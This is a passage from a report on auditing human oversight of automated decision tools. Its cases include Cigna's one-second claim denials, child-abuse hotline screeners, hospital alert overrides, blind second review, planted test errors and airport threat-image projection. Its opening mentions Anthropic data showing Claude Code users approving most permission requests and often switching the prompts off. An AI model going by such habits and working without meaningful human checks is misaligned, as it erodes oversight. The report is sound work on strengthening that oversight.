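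Users who reject that many plans are clearly capable of disagreeing. Anthropic thinks many of them approve commands out of habit, but it also accepts that most commands are probably safe and routine, in which case we'd expect a high approval rate. A user may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, without finding an error. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The 97% also leaves out requests that users had switched off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

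### Review time and Cigna's denials

The time between opening a file and deciding is usually the most that a reviewer can have spent reading it. A short time is therefore stronger evidence of a hasty review than a long time is of a careful one, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. An office should check whether reviewers take longer over complicated files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests two warning signs: review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and review times that don't rise as the work gets more complex.

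Neither sign is conclusive. A reviewer may decide a long benefits file quickly because the decision depends on one bank statement, or because they read the file the day before while waiting for a document. But some recorded times are too short for any such explanation.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PXDX, which checks whether a test or treatment is on the list the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor to sign.

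Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even one minute per claim would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in that period.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim therefore doesn't mean that doctors looked at each claim for that long.

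Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could use it to reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give further details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. This doesn't answer the point about time, and a patient whose claim fails can still face a bill.

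If the documents and the former doctors are right, the doctors can't have assessed these claims individually. A log can hardly provide stronger evidence that nobody reviewed a decision, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, said that it identified claims the company was entitled to deny. If it did so accurately, most of the denials could have been correct even without review by the doctors who signed them.

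At least one denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX denial. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an appeal process by the number of cases, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 2,000 claims and 5% of those claimants appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the log will show only 100 corrections and omit the other 1,900 errors. It will also show almost none of the claims that were wrongly granted, because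 people rarely appeal against a decision to pay them.

### Similar cases, different reviewers

If one reviewer never disagrees with the tool and a colleague with similar cases often does, at least one of them probably has something to learn from the other, but the log alone doesn't show which.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared call screeners on a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners take a call, look up the family's records and enter the details. They then see a risk score from 1 to 20 and recommend whether to investigate. The study covered 76 screeners and 28,736 referrals between late 2016 and the end of 2019, excluding cases where the screeners had no choice.

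Senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool arrived, recommended investigation more often than newer staff at almost every score. The newer permanent staff followed the score slightly more closely. In otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the scale raised the chance of investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for the senior group and 21 for the junior group, so neither group was simply doing what the score implied.

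The junior screeners seem to have followed the score more closely while still noticing other evidence, so their decisions do not clearly show more deference. A software fault had given many families the wrong score. When the displayed score was too low, screeners recommended investigation about 12 percentage points more often than for similar referrals for which the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference between junior and senior screeners in this respect. Both groups were much worse at correcting scores that were too high.

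Differences in the cases may also explain part of the gap between the groups. Average scores were almost the same, 13.3 for senior staff and 13.0 for junior staff, but supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. A frightened caller, for instance, might affect both who takes the case and what they decide without appearing in the data. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of whether a child was at risk, so they don't say which group decided better.

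An office can compare its reviewers more fairly by assigning them similar claims at random. It would still need to check some decisions by both reviewers who rarely override recommendations and those who often do.

### Grading overrides in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations with checking whether overrides were right. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or too high a dose. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Overriding usually takes a click or two, so a tired doctor is likely to override too many warnings.

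*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors graded the overrides. They read the patient's chart and used criteria from guidelines and earlier research to judge whether the doctor's reason was acceptable. For example, if a doctor wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug before, the graders could look for an earlier prescription.

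Graders judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Graders in the same study agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. They could therefore apply the criteria consistently, though the criteria could still be wrong. For drug interaction warnings, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another, so the hospitals, the alerts or the standards must have differed greatly.

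Similar override rates can conceal large differences in how many overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78% of warnings about drugs that may be unsafe for people with poor kidney function, and that only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. In a study of intensive care units in Boston, by contrast, 81.6% of 2,448 overrides were appropriate, according to HealthLeaders. Inappropriate overrides in the Boston study were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be linked to actual or potential harm from a drug, according to CRICO's summary.

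People may also override a tool often mainly because its recommendations are poor. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of the 382 alerts that experts reviewed (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so doctors who ignored most of them were largely right to do so. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the percentage would probably be higher across all alerts.

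Differences in doctors' override rates also gave little indication of how appropriate their overrides were. In the kidney study, the 25 doctors who overrode most often dismissed 95% of their alerts, while the others dismissed 79%, but the others' overrides were only slightly more likely to be appropriate.

A benefits office could copy the grading method, with inspectors who don't know what the reviewer decided. It would also have to grade confirmations, since they include most of the software's errors.

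A file can't show whether overriding a risk score was right, so Cohen and colleagues used rearrests within two years to judge overrides. Among people whose risk level officers had changed, the original levels predicted rearrest with an AUC of 0.67 and the new ones with an AUC of 0.56. For discretionary overrides alone, the AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

As with police protection under VioGén, closer supervision of people whom officers moved to a higher level may have prevented some rearrests and made good overrides look bad. The paper argues that this is unlikely because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But both sets cover the same people, who received the same supervision, so the overall rate would be the same under both however many rearrests the supervision prevented. The results are a reason to distrust the overrides, especially those under the sex offence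 policy, but they don't establish how good the officers' judgement was.

### Falling override rates

Suppose the benefits reviewers overrode 4% of recommendations in the software's first year and 2% in its second. If the software's error rate halved from 20% to 10%, the drop in overrides is unremarkable, because reviewers could have caught at most 20% of the errors in each year. If the error rate was 10% in both years, that maximum fell from 40% to 20%, and the office should find out why.

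Approvals may rise because the mix of claims has changed, or because reviewers have learned which recommendations they can trust. Experienced people sometimes change how they supervise without doing less of it. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the assistant more often. A log that recorded only approvals would make the experienced users look less careful than they were.

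A decline can also happen within a single working session. In a test with paid participants, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An office could look for a similar decline by recording how many decisions a reviewer has made since their last break.

Research on *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying proper attention to warnings because they get too many, suggests a better measure than the override rate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 reviews of the research and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They note that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation for overrides if doctors overrode every type of alert at a similar rate. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting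 fall in the share of appropriate responses from an established baseline. A benefits office would therefore need to grade a sample of decisions soon after the software arrives, because it can't recreate the baseline later.

### Which explanation fits?

The table shows roughly what we'd expect in the log if a low disagreement rate had only one cause. "Shared inputs" means the tool and the reviewer rely on the same evidence, and "unequal effort" means overriding takes more work or carries more risk than confirming.

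| Signal | Accurate tool | Shared inputs | Unequal effort | Time pressure | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides by score | More near the cut-off | More near the cut-off, but none where the file is wrong | Mostly obvious errors, few near the cut-off | Mostly errors that are quick to spot | Few at any score |
| Direction | Matches the tool's errors | Matches errors visible in the file | Fewer in the direction that brings more trouble | Fewer in the direction that takes longer | Few in either direction |
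| Case type | More where the tool errs more | Few where both rely on the same bad data | Fewer where the forms are longer | Fewer on long files | Few even where the tool errs more |
| Review time | Longer for complex files | Longer for complex files | Normal reading time, even for errors left unchanged | Short, especially when the queue is long | Often short, even when the queue is short |
| Differences between reviewers | Small | Small | Larger between teams with different managers | Follow workload | Follow trust in the tool |
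| Change over months | Falls as audited errors fall | Changes when the data sources change | Falls after new forms or penalties | Falls as the queue grows | Falls while audited errors stay the same |
| Overrides later upheld | Most, with few errors among confirmations | Most, until outside evidence arrives | Most, with many errors among confirmations | Mixed, with many errors among confirmations | Mixed, with many errors among confirmations |

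An office will usually have several of these causes at once, and careful people can produce odd patterns too, so the table is more useful for choosing the next check than for drawing a conclusion.

The office can separate time pressure from automation bias by looking at quiet weeks. If reviewers still confirm complicated claims within seconds, time pressure is not the main problem. The office can test for unequal effort by asking reviewers for an equally short reason whether they confirm or override, then checking whether overrides rise. Shared inputs are the hardest to detect, because most rows look the same as they would if the tool were accurate. Someone has to check the decisions against evidence that neither the software nor the reviewer had, such as tax records.

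### Quotas and minimum review times

These signals become less reliable once reviewers know that their manager expects a particular number. This is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to lose its value when people aim for it. Mitchell and colleagues raise it as a risk of monitoring reviewers and also warn that an employer may reuse the data to assess staff performance.

Suppose 600 of the benefits office's 800 overrides are right, which leaves 3,600 wrong decisions a year. A manager then requires reviewers to override 5% of recommendations, and they meet the quota by changing another 1,200 at random. About 100 of these extra overrides correct an error and about 1,100 create one. The override rate looks much better, but the office now makes roughly 4,600 wrong decisions a year.

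Minimum review times are just as easy to meet without doing the work. Ten minutes for each of 40,000 claims would take almost 6,700 hours a year, about twice what two full-time reviewers can work. The reviewers could still comply by opening several files at once and leaving them on the screen. If the manager also counts opened documents, the reviewers can click through each one. The log would then show long reviews of all the evidence, and the office would lose one of its few ways to spot careless work.

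Speed targets can do more direct harm. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. A later ProPublica report describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Doctors objected that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

An office can reduce these problems by using the log to select files for a second reading and not ranking staff on any single figure. For example, if a reviewer's times are unusually short, an inspector can regrade 50 of their decisions. Regrading takes more work than setting a quota, but reviewers can do well on it only by getting claims right.

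Even an honest and complete log doesn't show what a reviewer would have decided without the recommendation. Suppose two benefits reviewers each spend twelve minutes on the same claim, open every document and confirm the software's recommendation to refuse it. The first would have refused the claim anyway, while the second would have granted it but trusted the software over their own judgment. The two log entries are identical, and if the reviewers give reasons, both may cite the same rule. To find out what reviewers would have decided alone, the office has to record their decisions on at least some claims before they see the recommendation.

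## Testing reviewers with blind review and planted errors

An office can find out what its reviewers would decide alone by giving finished cases to a second reviewer who doesn't see the automated recommendation, by withholding the recommendation from reviewers in some new cases, or by asking them for a first judgement before showing it. It can also test whether reviewers catch *planted errors*, which are cases put in the queue with a recommendation known to be wrong.

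All of these tests need a *reference standard*, an independent way to establish the right answer. At the benefits office, two inspectors could apply the benefit rules to each file and settle any differences. The inspectors shouldn't know what the software recommended or what the reviewer decided. If they see the recommendation, they may defer to it too, and the test would then count some of the software's mistakes as right answers.

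### Blind second review

For a blind second review, the office draws a random sample of decided claims and removes the recommendation, the decision and any notes that reveal either. Another reviewer then decides each claim from the file. Suppose the blind reviewers differ from the software on 14% of claims, while the original reviewers differed from it on 2% of the same claims. Both groups had the same files, so the evidence in them can't explain why the original reviewers agreed with the software more often.

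The two groups may still judge claims differently. To check, the office can have reviewers swap files and give some files to two blind reviewers. If those two disagree on 10% of claims, that is roughly the normal rate of disagreement between colleagues working separately, and 2% looks very low by comparison.

Some laboratories already check their own staff this way. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), which examines evidence for criminal cases, introduced blind verification for firearms, in which a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing what the first found.

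Reviewing 500 claims at 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours of reviewers' time, plus the inspectors' work. The office has already decided these claims, so no claimant has to wait longer, but the office must correct any wrong decisions it finds.

The blinding can easily fail. A file may contain a letter asking for a document that the software flagged as missing, or evidence that arrived after the original decision, so the office has to restore each file to its earlier state. Blind reviewers also know that their answers won't affect anyone. If that makes them careless, they'll disagree with the software more often, and the manager may mistake their extra errors for independent judgement.

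### Withholding the recommendation at random

The office can also test reviewers during their normal work. The software produces a recommendation for every claim but hides it from the reviewer for 5% of claims, chosen at random. The office can therefore attribute any large difference between the two groups of decisions to whether reviewers saw the recommendation.

Suppose reviewers disagree with the software on 14% of claims when they can't see its recommendation and on 2% when they can, and that they get 88% of decisions right without it and 91.2% right with it. The office would need about 80 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in disagreement. For the same chance of detecting the smaller difference in accuracy, it would need about 1,400 in each group. If the office hides 5% of recommendations, collecting that many claims without a visible recommendation would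 take more than eight months.

At these rates, hiding the recommendation on 1,400 claims leads to about 45 more wrong decisions for real claimants. The office can prevent many of these errors by comparing each reviewer's decision with the hidden recommendation before the decision takes effect, and sending the 200 or so disagreements to another reviewer. But reviewers might be more accurate alone, in which case the software is already harming claimants in the ordinary queue. The office can't tell which group is worse off until it runs the test.

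Reviewers will notice that the recommendation is missing, and may take more care than usual or look up the recommendation on another screen. Using the software may also have changed their judgement. In an experiment on diagnosing diseases, von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated use of an AI could influence people's answers before they saw its advice on a new case. A test after several years of use therefore measures what reviewers would now decide without the recommendation, which may differ from what they would have decided if they had never used the software.

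### Recording a first judgement

Withholding recommendations shows their average effect but not which decisions they changed. To find that out, the office can ask reviewers to record a decision on each claim, then show them the recommendation and let them decide again. Researchers call this the *judge-advisor system*. Tsuchiya and Baba also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice, which can reveal its influence even when the answer stays the same.

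Suppose the benefits office does this for 500 randomly chosen claims, and inspectors then establish the right answers. Suppose also that reviewers never change their first judgement when the software agrees with it.

| First judgement and recommendation | Claims | Right after seeing the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 410 | 410 |
| Reviewer right, software wrong | 30 | 8 |
| Reviewer wrong, software right | 40 | 38 |
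| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 456 |

The reviewers are right on 440 of the 500 claims (88%) before they see the software's recommendation. The software is right on 450 (90%), and together they are right on 456 (91.2%).

Reviewers at first disagree with the software on 70 claims (14%), but they change their minds on 60 of them. They override the software on only 10 (2%), 8 correctly and 2 wrongly. The low override rate therefore can't mean that they had reached the same conclusions as the software on their own.

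Some of the 60 changes may not be deference. A reviewer who sees an unexpected recommendation may go back to the file, find a payslip they had missed and correct their own mistake. This could account for many of the 38 good changes. It is less likely to explain the 22 claims on which reviewers gave up a right answer that the file supported. Reviewers seem to defer heavily, and they catch only 8 of the software's 50 errors, or 16%.

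The reviewers and the software together are nonetheless more accurate than either alone. By deferring, the reviewers lose 22 right answers but gain 38. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list an AI system's performance with and without oversight among the measures an organisation could use. In this case, oversight adds 1.2 percentage points to the software's accuracy.

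That gain is based on ten overrides, eight of which were right. If overrides were as likely to be wrong as right, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The office would need a larger sample to be confident that its reviewers improve on the software, but 500 claims are enough to show that they rarely stick to their own view.

If the office saved money by having inspectors check only the 70 claims on which the reviewer and the software first disagreed, it would miss the 20 on which both were wrong. It would then put the software's error rate at 6% instead of 10%, and the catch rate at 27% instead of 16%. Shared errors can be the most common kind. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read mammograms first and a person read them second. The second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI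 had missed it too in 32 of those. To save time, the benefits office could check a random sample of the claims on which the reviewer and the software agreed, but it can't skip them all.

Asking reviewers for a first judgement may itself change how they decide, which is why some researchers use it as a form of cognitive forcing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which some participants saw an AI's prediction of rearrest immediately and others made their own first. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. An office can check whether the extra step changes its reviewers' decisions by comparing the override rate in the test with the rate in its ordinary queue. In the example both are 2%, which suggests that the step did not make reviewers more willing to disagree.

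Reviewers may also give a hasty first answer because they know help is coming. This would make their unaided judgement look worse than it is and exaggerate how much they gain from the software. The office can check for this by never showing the recommendation on some claims and telling reviewers that their first answer on those claims is final. If reviewers are much more accurate on those claims than in their first answers on the others, those first answers were probably careless.

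The test takes reviewers about as much time as a blind second review, but it puts claimants at less risk than withholding the recommendation, because reviewers see it before they make the final decision.

### Measuring changed judgements

The simplest measure is the share of first judgements that people change to match the tool. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction and counts only cases where the person and the tool initially disagreed. At the benefits office, people switched in 60 of 70 such cases, or 86%. Dividing by all 500 first judgements instead gives 12%, so a report should state which cases it counts.

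Risk scores need a different measure, because reviewers can move part of the way towards the tool's score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *weight of advice*, the fraction of that distance they move. A reviewer who moves from 4 to 6 after seeing a rating of 8 has a weight of advice of (6 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.5.

Neither measure shows whether the changes were improvements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two that do:

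Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first judgements followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. At the benefits office, relative AI reliance is 38 out of 40, or 95%, and relative self-reliance is 8 out of 30, or 27%. The second figure comes from only 30 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 44%.

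Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an online experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Among people who saw advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, nearly the reverse of the rates at the benefits office.

People gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time and a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time. They were about equally likely to switch whether the AI was right or wrong, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch. The paper instead takes the fact that they kept a right answer despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same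 at 69.5%. People given explanations did seem slightly better at telling good advice from bad, although the evidence for the increase in relative AI reliance was borderline.

An office should report the two measures together, because a reviewer who never changes a first judgement has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and one who always follows the tool has a relative AI reliance of 100%.

Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed used the "traditional view", which counts every final decision that follows wrong advice. By that standard, reviewers at the benefits office overrely on the software in 42 of the 50 cases where it is wrong, or 84%. Another 10 studies followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude cases where the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. This changes the figure to 22 of 30,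 or 73%. The remaining two studies used a third view, based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

The traditional figure is more relevant to a claimant, who gets the wrong decision whether or not the reviewer would have made the same error alone. The narrower figure is better evidence of deference because it includes only errors that the reviewer would have avoided alone. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, so they provide little basis for saying what score would be normal for trained officials.

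Schemmer and colleagues also offer a yes/no definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. The benefits office meets this definition, even though its reviewers abandon nearly three-quarters of their correct answers when the software is wrong. An office that employs reviewers mainly to protect people from the software's errors should give more weight to relative self-reliance and the catch rate.

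### Sensitivity and willingness to override

Reviewers may rarely override recommendations because they can't tell wrong ones from right ones, or because they need to be very sure before they disagree. *Signal detection theory* separates these explanations. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that researchers use the theory to study tasks such as finding weapons in luggage.

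At the benefits office, the signal is a wrong recommendation. A *hit* is disagreeing with a wrong recommendation, and a *false alarm* is disagreeing with a right one. The usual measures are:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A higher criterion means the person is less willing to disagree.

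| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 450 (8.9%) | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| Final decision | 8 of 50 (16%) | 2 of 450 (0.4%) | 1.62 | 1.81 |

Seeing the recommendation hardly changes the reviewers' sensitivity, but it makes them much less willing to disagree. If they had stopped examining the evidence once they saw the recommendation, we would expect their overrides to be closer to random and their sensitivity to fall. But the sensitivity estimate for final decisions is rough because it depends on only two false alarms, and with four it would be 1.38.

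The theory predicts that, with the same sensitivity, reviewers would be most accurate if they raised their override rate to about 4%. They would then catch about 28% of the software's errors instead of 16%, but they would also introduce more errors of their own, so overall accuracy would rise only from 91.2% to 91.5%. Larger gains would require better sensitivity, for example from clearer evidence or more time with each file. The office might still prefer the higher override rate if failing to correct an error does more harm than introducing one.

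This prediction assumes that the strength of the evidence follows normal curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations. Real benefits files may not fit that pattern, since some errors are obvious from one document and others can't be detected from the file.

*Beyond AI advice* applied a signal detection model to its ten datasets and found that people could not distinguish good advice from bad well enough and followed advice too rarely. The benefits reviewers have only the first problem, so measures that make people more willing to accept advice could help in those studies but make the reviewers' decisions worse.

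### Comparing reviewers with an ideal judge

The framework by Guo and colleagues measures how much accuracy people lose by following advice too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. It is based on a hypothetical ideal judge who sees the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the case, and chooses between the two answers.

The baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the better source, which at the benefits office is the software, at 90%. An ideal judge would choose the right answer whenever either source has it, which happens in 480 of the 500 claims, or 96%. Combining the reviewers and the software could therefore add up to 6 percentage points, but the reviewers add only 1.2.

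The framework explains the missing 4.8 points by comparing the reviewers with an ideal judge who must follow the software as often as they do, in 60 of the 70 disagreements. This judge follows it on all 40 claims where it is right and has to follow it on 20 where it is wrong, but can keep the reviewer's right answer on the other 10. This gives 460 right decisions, or 92%. The drop from 96% to 92% is the *reliance loss*, caused by following the software too often. The drop from 92% to 91.2% is the *discrimination loss*, caused by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain, here 6 points, which gives 67% and 13%.

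This seems to contradict the signal detection result that reviewers would gain only about 0.3 points by overriding more. The ideal judge gains a lot from more overrides because it always knows which answer is right, whereas real reviewers would make many of the extra overrides on claims where the software was right. Guo and colleagues treat a calculation like this one as an upper limit. They get a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases and telling the ideal judge only which source tends to be right in each group. The benefits office should make this more cautious estimate before it blames most of its losses on deference.

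Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge gained little from knowing their answers. Where that is true, better reliance can't make the person and the AI together much more accurate than the AI alone.

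### Planted errors

The accuracy of these measures depends on how many errors the tool makes. A sample of 500 claims contains about 50 wrong recommendations if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, but only about 5 if it is wrong in 1%. Testing reviewers on 200 wrong recommendations would take about 2,000 claims at a 10% error rate and 20,000 at 1%. With planted errors, the office needs only 200 test claims at either rate.

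The most realistic planted errors come from past claims on which inspectors found that the software had made a mistake. The office can change the name and other identifying details, restore the original recommendation and put the claim back in the queue. It can also reverse the recommendation on a claim that the software got right, but this may create an obvious error that the software would never make. In both cases, inspectors have already established the correct answer, which serves as the reference standard.

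Suppose the benefits office plants 200 errors over a year and reviewers catch 50. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 31%, which is enough to show that reviewers miss most planted errors. Estimates for individual reviewers are much less precise. A reviewer who catches 5 out of 20 could have a true rate from about 11% to 47%.

The 25% catch rate for planted errors is also suspiciously high. Reviewers can be catching at most 20% of the software's real errors, and in the 500-claim test they caught 16%. Chance could explain the gap between 25% and 20%, since the interval for the planted catch rate starts at 19%. But the planted errors may also have been easier to catch than the real ones, or reviewers may have recognised some of them as planted. The office should compare the two kinds of error before it treats the planted catch rate as the real one.

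A laboratory can disguise test cases well. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston laboratory's quality division studied how each department received its evidence, then made samples with known answers that looked like real cases. It submitted 973 between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests, although some analysts may not have reported their suspicions.

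The laboratory could do this partly because case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts who carry them out. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes this arrangement as necessary for blind testing. A benefits office would need a similar barrier, because reviewers who can telephone claimants or look them up in tax records would quickly recognize an invented claimant as a test.

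Tests should also include cases with nothing wrong to find. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the Houston laboratory submitted 89 negative samples and 228 positive ones at five concentrations. If every test claim at the benefits office had a wrong recommendation, reviewers who learned to recognise test claims could override them all. A reviewer who overrides every recommendation would also catch every planted error, even without recognising the test claims. The office therefore also has to check for overrides of correct recommendations.

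Planting too many errors can make reviewers more alert than they normally are. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session. An office that gives its reviewers a batch of test claims full of errors would likewise probably overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

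Planting 200 errors would barely change the benefits office's queue, which already contains 4,000 real errors. If the software made only 40 errors a year, planting 200 would increase the total sixfold. The office would then have to plant fewer errors and wait longer for a precise result.

Planting errors in live claims is dangerous. Reviewers missed 150 of the 200 planted errors, so 150 real claimants would have received a wrong decision if the office had reversed the recommendations on live claims. It should plant errors only in copies or invented claims, and make sure that no payment or letter can result. Test claims also take reviewers' time away from real ones, here about 67 hours a year if each gets a proper check. Telling staff in general terms that the queue contains test claims is fairer than keeping the programme secret, though it may make them more careful.

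### Threat image projection

Airport security has the oldest large-scale programme of this kind. *Threat image projection* software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the item, then gives the screener feedback. The item isn't actually in the bag, so missing it puts nobody in danger.

The programme is meant to improve detection as well as measure it. Because real weapons are so rare, screeners come to need stronger evidence before they report one, which contributes to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Projected images make threats more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Many countries require the programme. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before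 they return to work.

Screeners find most of the projected items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found a hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. These rates are far above the benefits office's 25%, but screeners in this system have no recommendation to follow or reject, so their results measure attention and skill rather than deference. A hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener could raise it by sending more harmless bags for a search.

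The 88% probably overstates how often screeners would find a real weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's projected images. The sample deliberately included extra images that had been missed, and after correcting for this, the researchers found that screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. A benefits office could similarly overstate how often its reviewers catch real errors if it planted errors by reversing recommendations on its simplest claims.

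Unrealistic images are less of a problem when comparing screeners. Screeners who find more projected items also tend to do better in a separate certification test. An airport can therefore use the system to help decide who needs training, even if it can't use it to estimate what share of real weapons it would miss.

Large programmes also have trouble keeping their data complete. In 2003, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was not using the system but planned to activate it fully that October, with many more images than before, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by the federal audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2005, GAO found that the TSA used the software only on machines that screen hand luggage, so it had no comparable data for checked bags. A later GAO review found that individual airports had not sent complete results to the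 national database in any of the years it examined, which limited what the TSA could learn about training. The TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

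## Using outcomes and natural experiments

Blind review and planted errors require a known right answer, but reviewers cannot tell from a file whether a defendant would miss a court date. When a tool predicts behaviour, the obvious way to judge overrides is by what happened afterwards. Researchers have also learned a lot from *natural experiments*, in which a software fault, a cut-off or an update changes what reviewers see without changing the cases.

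### Outcomes that nobody observes

A decision can prevent the outcome needed to judge it. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so the court never learns whether the detention was necessary. The reviewers' own decisions therefore determine which cases have known outcomes, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before trial. A judge releases 900 and overrides the tool by detaining the other 100. Of the 900, 126 (14%) commit *misconduct*, meaning that they miss a court date or police arrest them for a new crime. The overrides were all mistakes if none of the 100 detainees would have committed misconduct, and all correct if every one of them would have. The court's records would be the same in both cases. Assuming that the detainees were as risky as the people released doesn't help, because the judge presumably thought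 they were riskier and may have been right.

Random assignment offers a way round this. If chance decides which judge gets which case, all judges see a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient ones reveal what happens when people whom a stricter judge would detain go free. Suppose three judges each get 1,000 such defendants:

| Judge | Released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 12% |
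| B | 900 | 14% |
| C | 980 | 15.6% |

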